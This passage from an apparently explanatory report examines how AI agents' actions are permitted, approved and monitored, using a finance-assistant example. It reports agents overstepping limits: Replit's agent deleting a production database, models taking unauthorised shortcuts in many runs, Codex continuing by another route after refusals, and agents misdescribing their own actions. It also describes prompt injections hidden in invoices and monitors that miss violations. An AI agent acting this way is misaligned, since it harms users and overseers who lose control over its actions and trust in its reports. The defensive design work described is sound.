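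Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task did not require it, even if the participant was happy to accept it. At least 84% of the people asked in each group approved the call to the airport, and many would presumably welcome such a call in real life. The approval rates for private messages are more worrying, at 35% among people who approved every action and 74% among those with an "ask" rule. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for kinds of overreach that they had earlier said the assistant should never carry out. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but a limit that users waive this easily offers little protection against a persuasive request.

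The study was also limited to one short simulated day, with nobody's money or messages at risk. Yan assigned 19 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group after the original random assignment, to even up the numbers. Without them the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so they did not create the result. The designs differed in several ways at once, so the study shows that this set of four rules worked badly, but not that all standing rules do. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a company should not judge its permissions by whether users feel comfortable with them.

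Yan suggests letting people write narrower rules. For example, a user who repeatedly approves messages to one person could turn those approvals into an "allow" rule for that recipient. A narrow rule is easier to decide on in advance because the user can picture the cases it covers.

### Predicting a user's permissions

Software could also learn the rules from a user's earlier choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data a task might use, such as a passport number for a flight booking, participants chose to always share it, share it this time, refuse it this time or never share it.

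The researchers then built a model to predict these choices. One part bases its predictions on participants who gave similar answers, as an online shop does when it recommends products. A language model then receives the more confident predictions, along with the user's earlier decisions and some personal details, such as age and attitude to privacy. The combined system matched the user's choice 85.1% of the time.

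This is less impressive than it sounds. About 69% of the choices in the test data were to share, so a program that always shared would have been right that often. With no record of a user's past decisions, the model did slightly worse, at 66.9%. A history of one to four questions raised its accuracy to 77.7%. The full system still shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user would have refused.

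The model's accuracy rose to 94.4% when Wu and colleagues kept only its most confident predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would have to decide the rest. The model was also weak on payment details, which a finance assistant might handle. It was right about these only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it predicted a refusal when the user would have agreed. This error is safer than sharing data the user would have withheld, but it would send the user back to answering prompts.

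The researchers trained and tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. Participants gave these answers less than half the time and otherwise preferred to decide case by case, much like the people in Yan's study. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to choices people were already firm about.

A more basic objection is that past approvals may not show what a person wants. People approve things because they are tired, in a hurry or mistaken, and Wu and colleagues themselves list decision fatigue among the reasons phone users granted too many permissions. A model trained on such approvals would learn to reproduce them. It could score very well by accurately predicting what a tired person clicks, but it would remove the prompt at which the person might have noticed a problem.

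Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues shared data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed a task needed it, even though the study lasted only about 18 minutes and the researchers had warned them to be careful. Predictions seem better suited to suggesting a rule for the user to confirm, especially for data such as film preferences, where people mostly agree and little is at stake. Wu and colleagues also recommend referring uncertain cases to the user and making permissions easy to withdraw.

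### A permission table for the finance assistant

A company can avoid some of these problems by writing narrow rules and choosing "ask" only where a person's judgement would help. For the finance assistant, it could turn the earlier grading of actions into the following permissions, with payment caps taken from the procurement example.

| Action | Rule | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
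| Read invoices and orders | Allow | This year's records, read-only | The archive accepts only read requests from the assistant |
| Match invoices to orders | Allow | Results go into a separate worksheet | The accounting system gives the assistant write access to that worksheet alone |
| Draft a payment | Allow | Known supplier, matched invoice, at most $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month | The payment system checks every draft |
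| Draft any other payment | Never | A clerk prepares it | The payment system rejects the draft |
| Send totals to the auditor | Ask | One address and one file, which the accounting system generates | The mail system checks both and waits for a clerk's approval |
| Send anything else outside the company | Never | None | The mail system rejects the message |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Never | The assistant may suggest a change in the worksheet | Its credential gives no write access to supplier records |
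| Release payments | Never | A person releases them | Its credential does not include this right |
| Anything not listed | Never | Someone must add a rule first | Each system refuses by default |

The assistant has its own identity and receives a new token for each job. The token for drafting payments works only with the payment system, names the clerk who asked for the work, and expires when the job should be finished. If someone steals it, they can draft payments to known suppliers until it expires, but they cannot read the archive or move money.

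Suppose an invoice contains hidden text claiming that the supplier has a new bank account and needs the money today. The injection may cause the assistant to request a change to the supplier's record, but the supplier database rejects the request because the assistant does not have permission to make that change. The assistant might then put the new account number into a draft payment. The payment system should therefore take account numbers from the supplier's record and ignore any that the assistant provides.

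The earlier report.csv attack also fails, because the mail system will attach only the file of totals that the accounting system produced. The clerk does not have to spot the wrong data in an ordinary-looking attachment.

Refusing every unlisted action will sometimes stop legitimate work until someone adds a rule, and busy staff may add one that is far too broad. Yan's proxy instead asks the user about unlisted actions. That may suit a personal assistant whose tasks vary from day to day, but the finance assistant does much the same work every week, so the company can expect new kinds of action to be rare.

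The rules cannot catch every bad payment. A known supplier might send an invoice that matches a real order but charges $4,800 for goods that never arrived. The assistant could draft the payment without breaking any rule, and only the person who releases the money could stop it.

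## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

In the finance assistant's permission table, only the auditor's email needs a person's approval. General-purpose agents ask for approval far more often, because few users could write such a narrow table for work that changes every day. Each prompt works as a safeguard only if the person answering it would refuse a harmful action, and the evidence on whether people do so is discouraging.

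### How people answer an agent's prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated reviewer would replace most of the prompts. Anthropic does not explain the rise. Even a perfect approver would accept 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were harmful.

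The figure for plans is more revealing. When Claude Code presents a plan before it starts work, users reject 39% of the time. They evidently do read and push back when the question seems worth their attention. (A user may reject a plan merely because they wanted a different design, so the 39% says little about their ability to spot danger.)

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention to approval prompts as the prompts repeat. In the survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

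Just over three quarters of the same practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If these reports are accurate, fatigue does the least harm where the stakes are highest. But people are poor judges of their own inattention, and Anthropic has tested what they do when such prompts appear.

### One dangerous command per person

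Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a human approver.

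The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic adds that the reviewer alone stopped 800 and the person alone stopped 6. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company required both the reviewer and the person to approve a command before it ran, it would stop 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) with the reviewer alone. The gain is small because people caught only 6 of the reviewer's 116 misses, about 5%. The reviewer would have stopped nearly everything that people caught.

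People also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who rush may also get through more prompts, so some of the decline may come from a larger share of rushed testers late in sessions rather than from fatigue.

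There are good reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. The testers worked in an artificial codebase that was not their own, so they had nothing to lose and little basis for knowing which commands were normal. A developer guarding their own production database might well do better. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so they had no chance to learn from a mistake. The comparison included only clearly dangerous commands, so it favours blocking and does not measure how many harmless commands a reviewer would have stopped.

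People have done much better in other experiments. With a conventional approval prompt, participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of unsafe requests, and Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they decided on every action. However, half of the requests in Hossain's study and more than a third in Yan's were unsafe, and nobody answered more than 18 prompts. A working developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts for each harmful one, so Anthropic's figure of 13.6% is probably closer to ordinary use, though the rate in any particular office may differ.

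### When a prompt is worth its cost

A company can compare what a prompt is likely to save with what it costs. Let p be the chance that an action would cause harm if it ran, L the loss if it did, and d the chance that the approver stops it. Asking is worthwhile when

p × L × d > the cost of asking.

For example, if one action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001) and the harm costs $5,000, the expected loss is $5 per action. A conventional prompt took a median of 16.3 seconds in the study by Hossain and colleagues. If the approver's time is worth $60 an hour, a prompt of that length costs $0.27.

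| Chance that the approver stops a harmful action | Expected saving per prompt | Cost of asking | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | $0.85 | $0.27 | Yes |
| 13.6% (average of Anthropic's testers) | $0.68 | $0.27 | Yes |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | $0.25 | $0.27 | No |

The same action can therefore warrant an approval prompt in the morning but not in the afternoon. Asking an approver who catches 17% of harmful actions is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds about $1,600, and that threshold rises to about $5,400 if the approver catches only 5%.

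The last row slightly overstates the cost of prompts, because someone who clicks "approve" by reflex does not spend 16 seconds on it. A two-second glance costs about 3 cents, and even a 5% catch rate would justify that. But this cost covers only the user's time. A prompt also breaks the user's concentration on their own work and may make them less attentive to later prompts.

The loss of attention could easily cost more than the time. If the catch rate fell steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt would lower it by about 0.24 percentage points. With $5 at stake each time, every later prompt would be worth 1.2 cents less. One needless prompt with 50 more to follow would then cost about 60 cents in lost protection, more than twice the cost of the time spent answering it. The steady decline is an assumption, and real attention probably recovers after breaks. Still, because each prompt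 can weaken later ones, a company should rank actions by expected loss (p × L) rather than test each one in isolation. It should start asking at the top of the list and stop when one more kind of prompt would weaken the others by more than it saves.

People also refuse actions that are harmless. If f is the share of harmless actions they refuse and W the cost of each mistaken refusal, the rule becomes

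p × L × d > the cost of asking + (1 − p) × f × W.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants who saw the conventional prompt refused 8.3% of benign requests. If each such refusal wastes five minutes, worth $5, that adds about 42 cents to the cost of a prompt, bringing the full cost to 69 cents. Asking for approval is still worth that cost at a catch rate of 17%, but falls just short at 13.6%. The 8.3% may be too high for everyday work, because those participants had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of all prompts, including any they are right to reject, so at $5 each, wrong refusals could add at most about 15 cents per prompt.

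A refusal may also fail to prevent the harm. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route stayed within the limits they had tried to set. So d should measure how often the approver prevents the harm, which may be less often than they click "refuse".

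The hardest number to find is p. If only one action in ten thousand were harmful, the saving at a 17% catch rate would drop from 85 cents to 8.5 cents, and the prompt would cost more than it saved. A company can roughly estimate p from its own incidents, and should use a higher figure for anything the agent does after reading material from outsiders, such as a supplier's invoice.

The rule compares asking for approval with letting the action run, but there are other options. Suppose an action has the same one-in-a-thousand risk but a possible loss of $500,000. At a 5% catch rate, a prompt costs 27 cents and saves an expected $25, so it is well worth showing, but it leaves $475 of the expected $500 loss in place. An organisation facing that risk should look for a stronger limit or keep the agent from taking the action at all. When a prompt is not worth showing, the organisation should also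 be careful about concluding that the action is safe to allow, because the approver may just be too tired to catch problems.

The results fairly clearly favour requiring approval for the finance assistant's email to the auditor but not for its invoice matches. If the assistant matched 200 invoices a week and asked about each match, a clerk would spend 54 minutes answering prompts about work that anyone can correct before payment. Asking about the auditor's email adds only one prompt a week. If wrong disclosures would cost $5,000 each and an unhurried clerk would catch half of them, that prompt would save more than it costs as long as more than about one email in 9,200 is wrong.

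### Ways of asking less

Wang and colleagues compare the remedies for approval fatigue that researchers have proposed and vendors have shipped. They conclude that every remedy in common use either widens what the agent may do or relies on another safeguard, such as a sandbox, being set up correctly.

The most common remedy is an "always allow" button, which turns one approval into a permanent permission. Wang and colleagues consider it the worst remedy for long-term security because each click expands what the agent may do and hardly anything later reduces it. Only two of the 21 systems they examined, OpenClaw and the administrator controls in Cursor, let people narrow overly broad permissions.

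According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt as of June 2026. It says that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules for running languages such as Python. Those rules are nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. Anthropic does not say whether the last two figures are shares of all users or of those with a rule. A user who clicks "always allow" on a harmless script may not realise how much else the rule covers.

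A user may also click "always allow" because they are tired or facing a deadline, rather than because they have a settled preference. Salerno and colleagues make a similar argument about repeated approvals. The option is reasonable for an action that is narrow and easy to undo, such as running a code formatter in one folder, but a tired user is likely to choose it when there are too many requests to examine.

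Session-wide approval lets an agent act without asking again until the session ends, so mistakes do not accumulate from month to month. GitHub's Copilot CLI offers this. However, the agent's activity can change after the user has approved the session. An agent that starts by tidying a spreadsheet may read a malicious email an hour later and still have the same authority. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during development work. Session-wide approval would be safer if it never covered production systems, payments or messages to outsiders.

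Approving a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one. Cognition's coding agent Devin asks the user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code changes. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plans seriously, and a plan is easier to compare with the original request than a single shell command is. But the user approves the plan before the agent carries it out. The finance assistant's plan might be to match the invoices, draft the payments and email the totals. If the fourth invoice contains a prompt injection, the assistant encounters it after the clerk has approved the plan.

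An agent's actions can differ from its own description of them even when nobody is attacking it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents, and the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the action it carried out. In one travel booking, the agent listed a click on July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9. Plan approval therefore needs software that holds the agent to the plan, for example by allowing only the tools and recipients the plan mentions and asking the user to approve any others.

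Risk-based screening lets low-risk actions run and interrupts the user only for the rest. Wang and colleagues consider it the most promising option. They cite RTBAS, a research system that prevented every targeted attack in its developers' experiments while completing only 2% less useful work. They write that no product had adopted the approach by April 2026, although their survey lists Cursor as prompting only when it estimates high risk. Anthropic moved in this direction in August, when it made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, with the user consulted mainly when the agent cannot get past a block.

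Screening can lose much of its protection if a person makes the final decision on flagged commands. Suppose the reviewer sends every command it would have blocked to a person who answers as the testers did in the 1,053-tester study. That person would approve 800 of the 937 commands, leaving only 137 blocked. A rare prompt that carries a warning would probably receive more attention than the testers gave, but even an approver who refused 45% would let through more than half of what the reviewer had caught. Blocking a clearly dangerous action outright, and requiring a separate, deliberate step to override the block, is safer. A prompt makes more sense where the reviewer is unsure what the user wants, since the user can supply that information.

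These remedies can be combined. The clerk using the finance assistant could approve a plan on Monday morning, the software could then run the matching without prompts, and anything outside the plan could need the clerk's approval.

### Where to place checks in a long task

Some checks catch ordinary errors, such as the wrong date or item, before the agent builds more work on them. Zhou and colleagues treat the timing of these checks as a scheduling problem. An early mistake can spoil everything after it if the agent works alone to the end, but one of their participants complained that users might as well do the job themselves if the agent stops at every step.

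They found that people who discover a bad result usually go through the same sequence. They confirm whether the result is right, diagnose the problem by stepping through the agent's history from the beginning, correct the faulty step, and wait while the agent redoes everything from there. The scheduling model estimates how long this would take for each possible position of the next check. If the user last verified step i and might next check at step j, the expected time is roughly

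time to check step j
+ (chance that all steps up to j are right) × (expected time to finish from j)
+ for each step m where the first error might be: (chance that it is there) × (time to find it, correct it and redo the work up to j + expected time to finish from step m − 1).

The chance that an agent gets every step right is the product of the chances for each step, so it falls quickly as steps are added. Zhou and colleagues assumed success rates of 87.5% per step for an 8-step shopping task, 91% for a 12-step image-editing task and 93% for 16 steps of a cooking game. In all three cases, the agent would finish without an error only about a third of the time. The software works backwards from the end of the task, choosing where the next check after each position should go to minimise total time. Checks are closer together where the agent is unreliable or a redo is slow.

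To test the schedule, 48 people from a university community supervised simulated agents on these three tasks, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. People spent more time confirming but less time finding errors and waiting for the agent to repeat its work. Of the 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred the scheduled version.

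Almost all the time saved came from catching early mistakes. Scheduled checks cut task time by about 29% when the error occurred near the start and by about 2% when it occurred in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it occurred late. A company that can fit only one check into a long task should probably put it early, after the agent has shown how it understands the request. For the finance assistant, that could mean reviewing the first ten matched invoices before it continues with the other 190.

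People may misjudge where checks are needed. Participants expected few checks on the shopping task because it seemed trivial, but agents often failed at it. A schedule based on measured error rates would interrupt them more than they thought reasonable, and some users might then switch the checks off.

In the experiment, six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so scheduled checks would save less time with a more reliable agent. The experiment compared them only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show how they compare with approving each action.

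More seriously for security, the model accounts only for time. It assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, which is possible when filling a shopping basket but not after making a payment or sending an email. It also assumes that a user who checks a step can tell whether it is wrong. The eight people observed missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, and Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands far more often. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include money and other risks, and could require a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent seems. Until then, a company can use the model to schedule checks on work that the agent can redo, and require separate approval immediately before any irreversible action.

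### Decisions to leave with a person

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though people often approve dangerous commands. It wrote in March that its automated reviewer was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes.

This advice is compatible with the 13.6% because the two concern different kinds of review. The testers were answering a stream of prompts while doing something else. An engineer is in a much better position if they set aside ten minutes to review a proposed change to a production database that they know and will have to repair if it breaks. Nobody has measured how much better in a comparable experiment, so the case for careful review rests partly on common sense. The rule also supports it. Ten minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour costs $10. With $500,000 at stake and a one-in-a-thousand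 chance of harm, the review is worth that cost if it catches as few as 2% of harmful changes. However, it is only practical if such changes are rare enough for the engineer to give each one special attention.

Ambiguous instructions are another reason to ask for approval. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. The command was ordinary, and its danger depended on which job the user meant. Anthropic found that when its reviewer let a dangerous action through, the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history.

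A better model would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would still lack any information the user left out. Wang and colleagues cite experiments on vague programming tasks in which letting the agent ask questions improved its success by up to 74%. They also suggest asking these questions at the start, when the user is already thinking about the task, to reduce later interruptions. This seems sensible, but they have not tested it.

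Unlike a request for approval, a question about intent, such as "Which of these three jobs do you want to cancel?", has no default answer that a tired person can give by reflex. The user has to look at the jobs, or at least pick one.

Other decisions belong to the user even when the instruction is clear, because they affect the user's money, relationships or obligations. An agent can work out that a company owes two suppliers $4,000 each and has enough in its account to pay only one. The company should decide which supplier can wait, and its choice may depend on whether one is close to bankruptcy or did the owner a favour last year. A reviewer trained to spot dangerous actions would not flag either payment.

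## Designing the approval request

A clerk who receives an approval prompt needs to know what the company authorised, exactly what will happen if they approve, and how the agent's earlier steps relate to the action. A conventional prompt describes the next action, often vaguely, and leaves out the rest.

In the earlier report.csv case, the finance assistant might build the attachment itself from raw invoice rows, even though the clerk told it to send the auditor "summary totals only". Even a careful clerk could still approve sending the file, because nothing in the approval prompt shows what it was built from.

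Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which people can recognise only by connecting an action to earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the action itself, as when an agent tries to pay a forbidden recipient. Displaying the recipient's name in large type would help people notice a local violation like this, but not the one involving report.csv.

### How permitted steps add up to a violation

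In the example from Hossain and colleagues, a malicious note from a supplier causes the violation, but agents also exceed their authorisation without an attacker. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 language models on 648 tasks, each with a legitimate route and a tempting shortcut that the user had not authorised. In one task, the agent had to draft a follow-up email. It already had the contact record it needed, but it could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox for extra material.

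The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks took an unauthorised step in 43% to 61% of their runs. These steps were usually avoidable, since on 86% of the tasks analysed at least one run finished without one. Cao and colleagues built the shortcuts to be tempting, so these figures do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

The most common unauthorised step was reading too much data, and it usually came in the first half of a run. When the user sees the request to approve the finished email, the agent may have already searched the manager's mailbox many steps earlier, and this may not be apparent from the draft. The user can still stop the agent from sending the material on, but only a limit on what the agent could read would have kept the mailbox private.

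*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes other cases in which every step passes its own check but the whole job breaks a rule. In the simplest, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval, and no more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day, each within the $100 limit, for a total of $270. Someone who sees only the third purchase cannot tell that it breaks the daily limit, so the software has to keep a running total.

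Checking too early can cause the same problem. Suppose an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. The software checks an account when its records show $210,000. A later document raises the total to $285,000, but the software does not repeat the check. An approval can also go out of date if the agent keeps working on a file after a person has approved it.

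Summaries can also drop facts an approver needs. In another of these examples, an insurance application contains five facts that matter to the decision, including pending litigation and a large loss still under investigation. Each step accurately condenses what it received but leaves a little out. The underwriter reads the final summary carefully, sees one of the five facts and approves. Reading more carefully would not have helped, because the summary omitted the other four. Kurady and colleagues' examples are hypothetical and they report no experiment, but none is needed to show that three purchases of $90 exceed $250.

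### How the Cumulative Consent Ledger works

The Cumulative Consent Ledger, a research system designed by Hossain and colleagues, shows the approver the relevant history. None of the 21 agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026 let users label where data came from or how much to trust it.

The ledger starts with a recorder that logs each tool call as it runs, including the operation, its actual arguments, the files or accounts involved, the observed effects and references to the supporting evidence. The log excludes the agent's own description of its work, and the design assumes that nobody can tamper with it. Excluding the agent's account makes sense even without an attack. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) reports a test of multi-agent systems in which models that wrote their own records of where material came from produced complete ones in only 69% of cases, compared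 with 100% for records kept by the surrounding software.

The ledger also tracks lineage, meaning which files derive from which. When the agent makes a new file, the tracker applies this rule:

ancestry of the new file ⊇ ancestry of input 1 ∪ ancestry of input 2 ∪ … ∪ ancestry of input k

A new file inherits at least the combined ancestry of everything that went into it. If the assistant copies invoice rows into a temporary file and then saves part of that file as report.csv, the ancestry of report.csv still includes the raw invoices. The tracker does not check whether any particular row survived, so it may overstate what a file contains, but it should not silently lose a sensitive source.

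Knowing that the file came from the raw invoices isn't enough to decide whether the assistant may send it, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from them. The monitor, the part of the ledger that checks actions against the user's restriction, therefore has to consider how the agent derived the file, for example whether it added up the rows or copied them.

Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect of the action and its history. Here, the effect would be to send raw invoice rows to the auditor. The monitor then returns one of three verdicts:

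- Unknown, if the record is too incomplete to trace the history of the action.
- Violation, if the effect would break the user's restriction.
- Allowed, in all other cases.

With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to treat missing evidence as proof of either safety or harm. The approver sees the effect but not the verdict, and has to compare the effect with the restriction. Four principles determine what appears on the screen:

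- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the clerk does not have to remember it.
- Show the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from the recorder, not from the agent's paraphrase.
- Combine the consequence. A statement directly above the buttons connects the action to its history. It begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and adds that approval would send the file to the auditor.
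- Keep every claim checkable. The clerk can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the screen shows any gaps in the evidence as gaps.

Software must also ensure that the action it executes is the one the person approved. For example, *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying the approval to the exact file, policy version and evidence that the person reviewed.

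### How people used the ledger

Hossain and colleagues tested the design on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. An exact-action prompt added the tool's precise arguments. A chronological log added the user's original restriction and a list of everything the agent had done. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence.

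| | Conventional prompt | Exact-action prompt | Chronological log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Time for 100 decisions at the median | 27 minutes | 39 minutes | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |

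Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. Adding information accounted for 22.5 of those points, and reorganising the same facts accounted for the other 8.3. The gain from reorganising is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the ledger and the log was −7.9 points (95% credible interval −19.7 to 3.8), so the ledger might prevent many more unsafe approvals than the log, make no difference, or do slightly worse. A company that cannot build a ledger could still get much of the benefit from a complete log.

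The study does not show which of the added facts helped most. The log introduced the restriction and the history together, so the quoted restriction may account for much of the improvement. Quoting the restriction might help less in ordinary use, where the approver often wrote it and may remember it.

There is also no clear evidence that the ledger helps most with the cumulative violations it was built for. People approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with the ledger and 29 with the log. They approved 7 of 40 local violations with the ledger and 10 with the log, which is almost the same improvement in percentage points. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed for these cases, and that a small diagram of the lineage might work better.

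Fuller information also led people to approve fewer legitimate requests (85.8%, down from 91.7%). Some of the drop in approvals of unsafe requests may therefore reflect general suspicion. But suspicion alone would not explain why people also understood the requests better, or why approvals fell about five times as much for unsafe requests as for legitimate ones.

Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rarer than in their study. The ledger is as vulnerable to habituation as any other prompt if people stop reading it.

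### When the monitor is wrong

Participants in the study always saw correct consequence statements. In real use, the monitor has to find the consequences itself, and if it misses one, the approver never sees it.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 120 points at which an agent was about to commit a violation. It detected 107 of them (89.2%), returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. It detected 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. On 120 matching harmless actions, it raised 5 false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. The 120 violations were scripted variants of 24 templates, which limits their variety.

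Tracking the history greatly improved detection. The monitor detected only 60.0% of cumulative violations without the links between files, and 20.0% without its running record of earlier steps. When part of the event log was missing, it detected 63.8%. Many companies would have incomplete logs, because some of their tools do not log every action.

A wrong statement could do more harm than a vague prompt. If the ledger wrongly describes report.csv as a file of totals, a clerk may stop looking for problems they might still have considered after a vague prompt. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this danger and propose showing people deliberately wrong statements to see whether they notice, but have not yet done so.

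They also tested the monitor as a gate that blocks both violations and unknowns without asking anyone. With one agent, unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 of 120. They suggest using the gate for clear cases and sending the unknowns to a person, explaining what evidence is missing. This would be a good use of the clerk's time, since the clerk may know where a file came from when the log doesn't show it.

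### What a fuller prompt costs

If an agent makes 100 requests an hour, reviewing them would take an approver about 27 minutes with the conventional prompt, 55 with the ledger and 64 with the chronological log. One person could not keep up with the log, and the ledger would leave almost no time for other work. These estimates use median decision times. The true figures are probably higher because a few very slow decisions raise the average above the median.

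For an occasional request, the extra time hardly matters. At $60 an hour, the additional 16.9 seconds cost 28 cents. Approvers also refuse more legitimate requests, which adds 29 cents per prompt if each refusal costs $5. In return, they stop 75.8% of unsafe requests instead of 45.0%. At those rates, the ledger is worth its extra cost when the expected loss from an action exceeds about $1.90, equivalent to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1,900.

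The calculation leaves out the cost of building the ledger, and it depends on people still catching as much as they did in a 20-minute study. They are more likely to do so with a few full prompts than with a hundred an hour. For the finance assistant, reading the auditor's email would take about half a minute each week.

### Clearer displays can raise false confidence

An interface can make evidence easier to read without improving people's decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

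The study began with the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the child's price because it could not find the real one, and only three of the six people noticed the estimate.

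The researchers then tried three shorter displays. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a cited summary and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

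The last study was a controlled comparison of the original display with a new one that combined the most useful features. The new display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions and linked both to the evidence. Each participant judged two correct and two wrong answers with each display.

Accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of only two judgements out of 48. People who correctly spotted a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. But when people missed an error, their average confidence on a seven-point scale rose from 3.64 with the old display to 4.82 with the new one. The increase was 0.85 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

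The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display therefore did not reduce missed errors in this small sample, and people using it felt surer about the ones they missed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed. The display put one beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even if it had not been.

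The ledger avoids this mistake by taking its facts from a separate recorder and showing no verdict. People who used it also had better-calibrated confidence than those who used the log. This is encouraging, but the two experiments are hard to compare because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants whether an answer was correct, while Hossain and colleagues asked them whether to allow an action and never showed a false consequence statement.

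Links to evidence may affect people's trust in an AI system more than their reliance on its output. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links a language model's claims about research papers to the supporting evidence. Participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it did not differ significantly.

Making the evidence in an approval request quick to check is a reasonable aim. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people accepted fewer wrong AI outputs when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious. It cautions that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions also apply to autonomous actions.

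### A checklist for an approval prompt

According to Salerno and colleagues, users want to know whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) recommends showing only evidence that bears on the decision, and separating facts that software has verified from summaries that the model wrote. Nobody has tested all of the following features together, but each addresses a problem described above. A designer should:

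- Quote the relevant restriction in the user's own words, such as "summary totals only".
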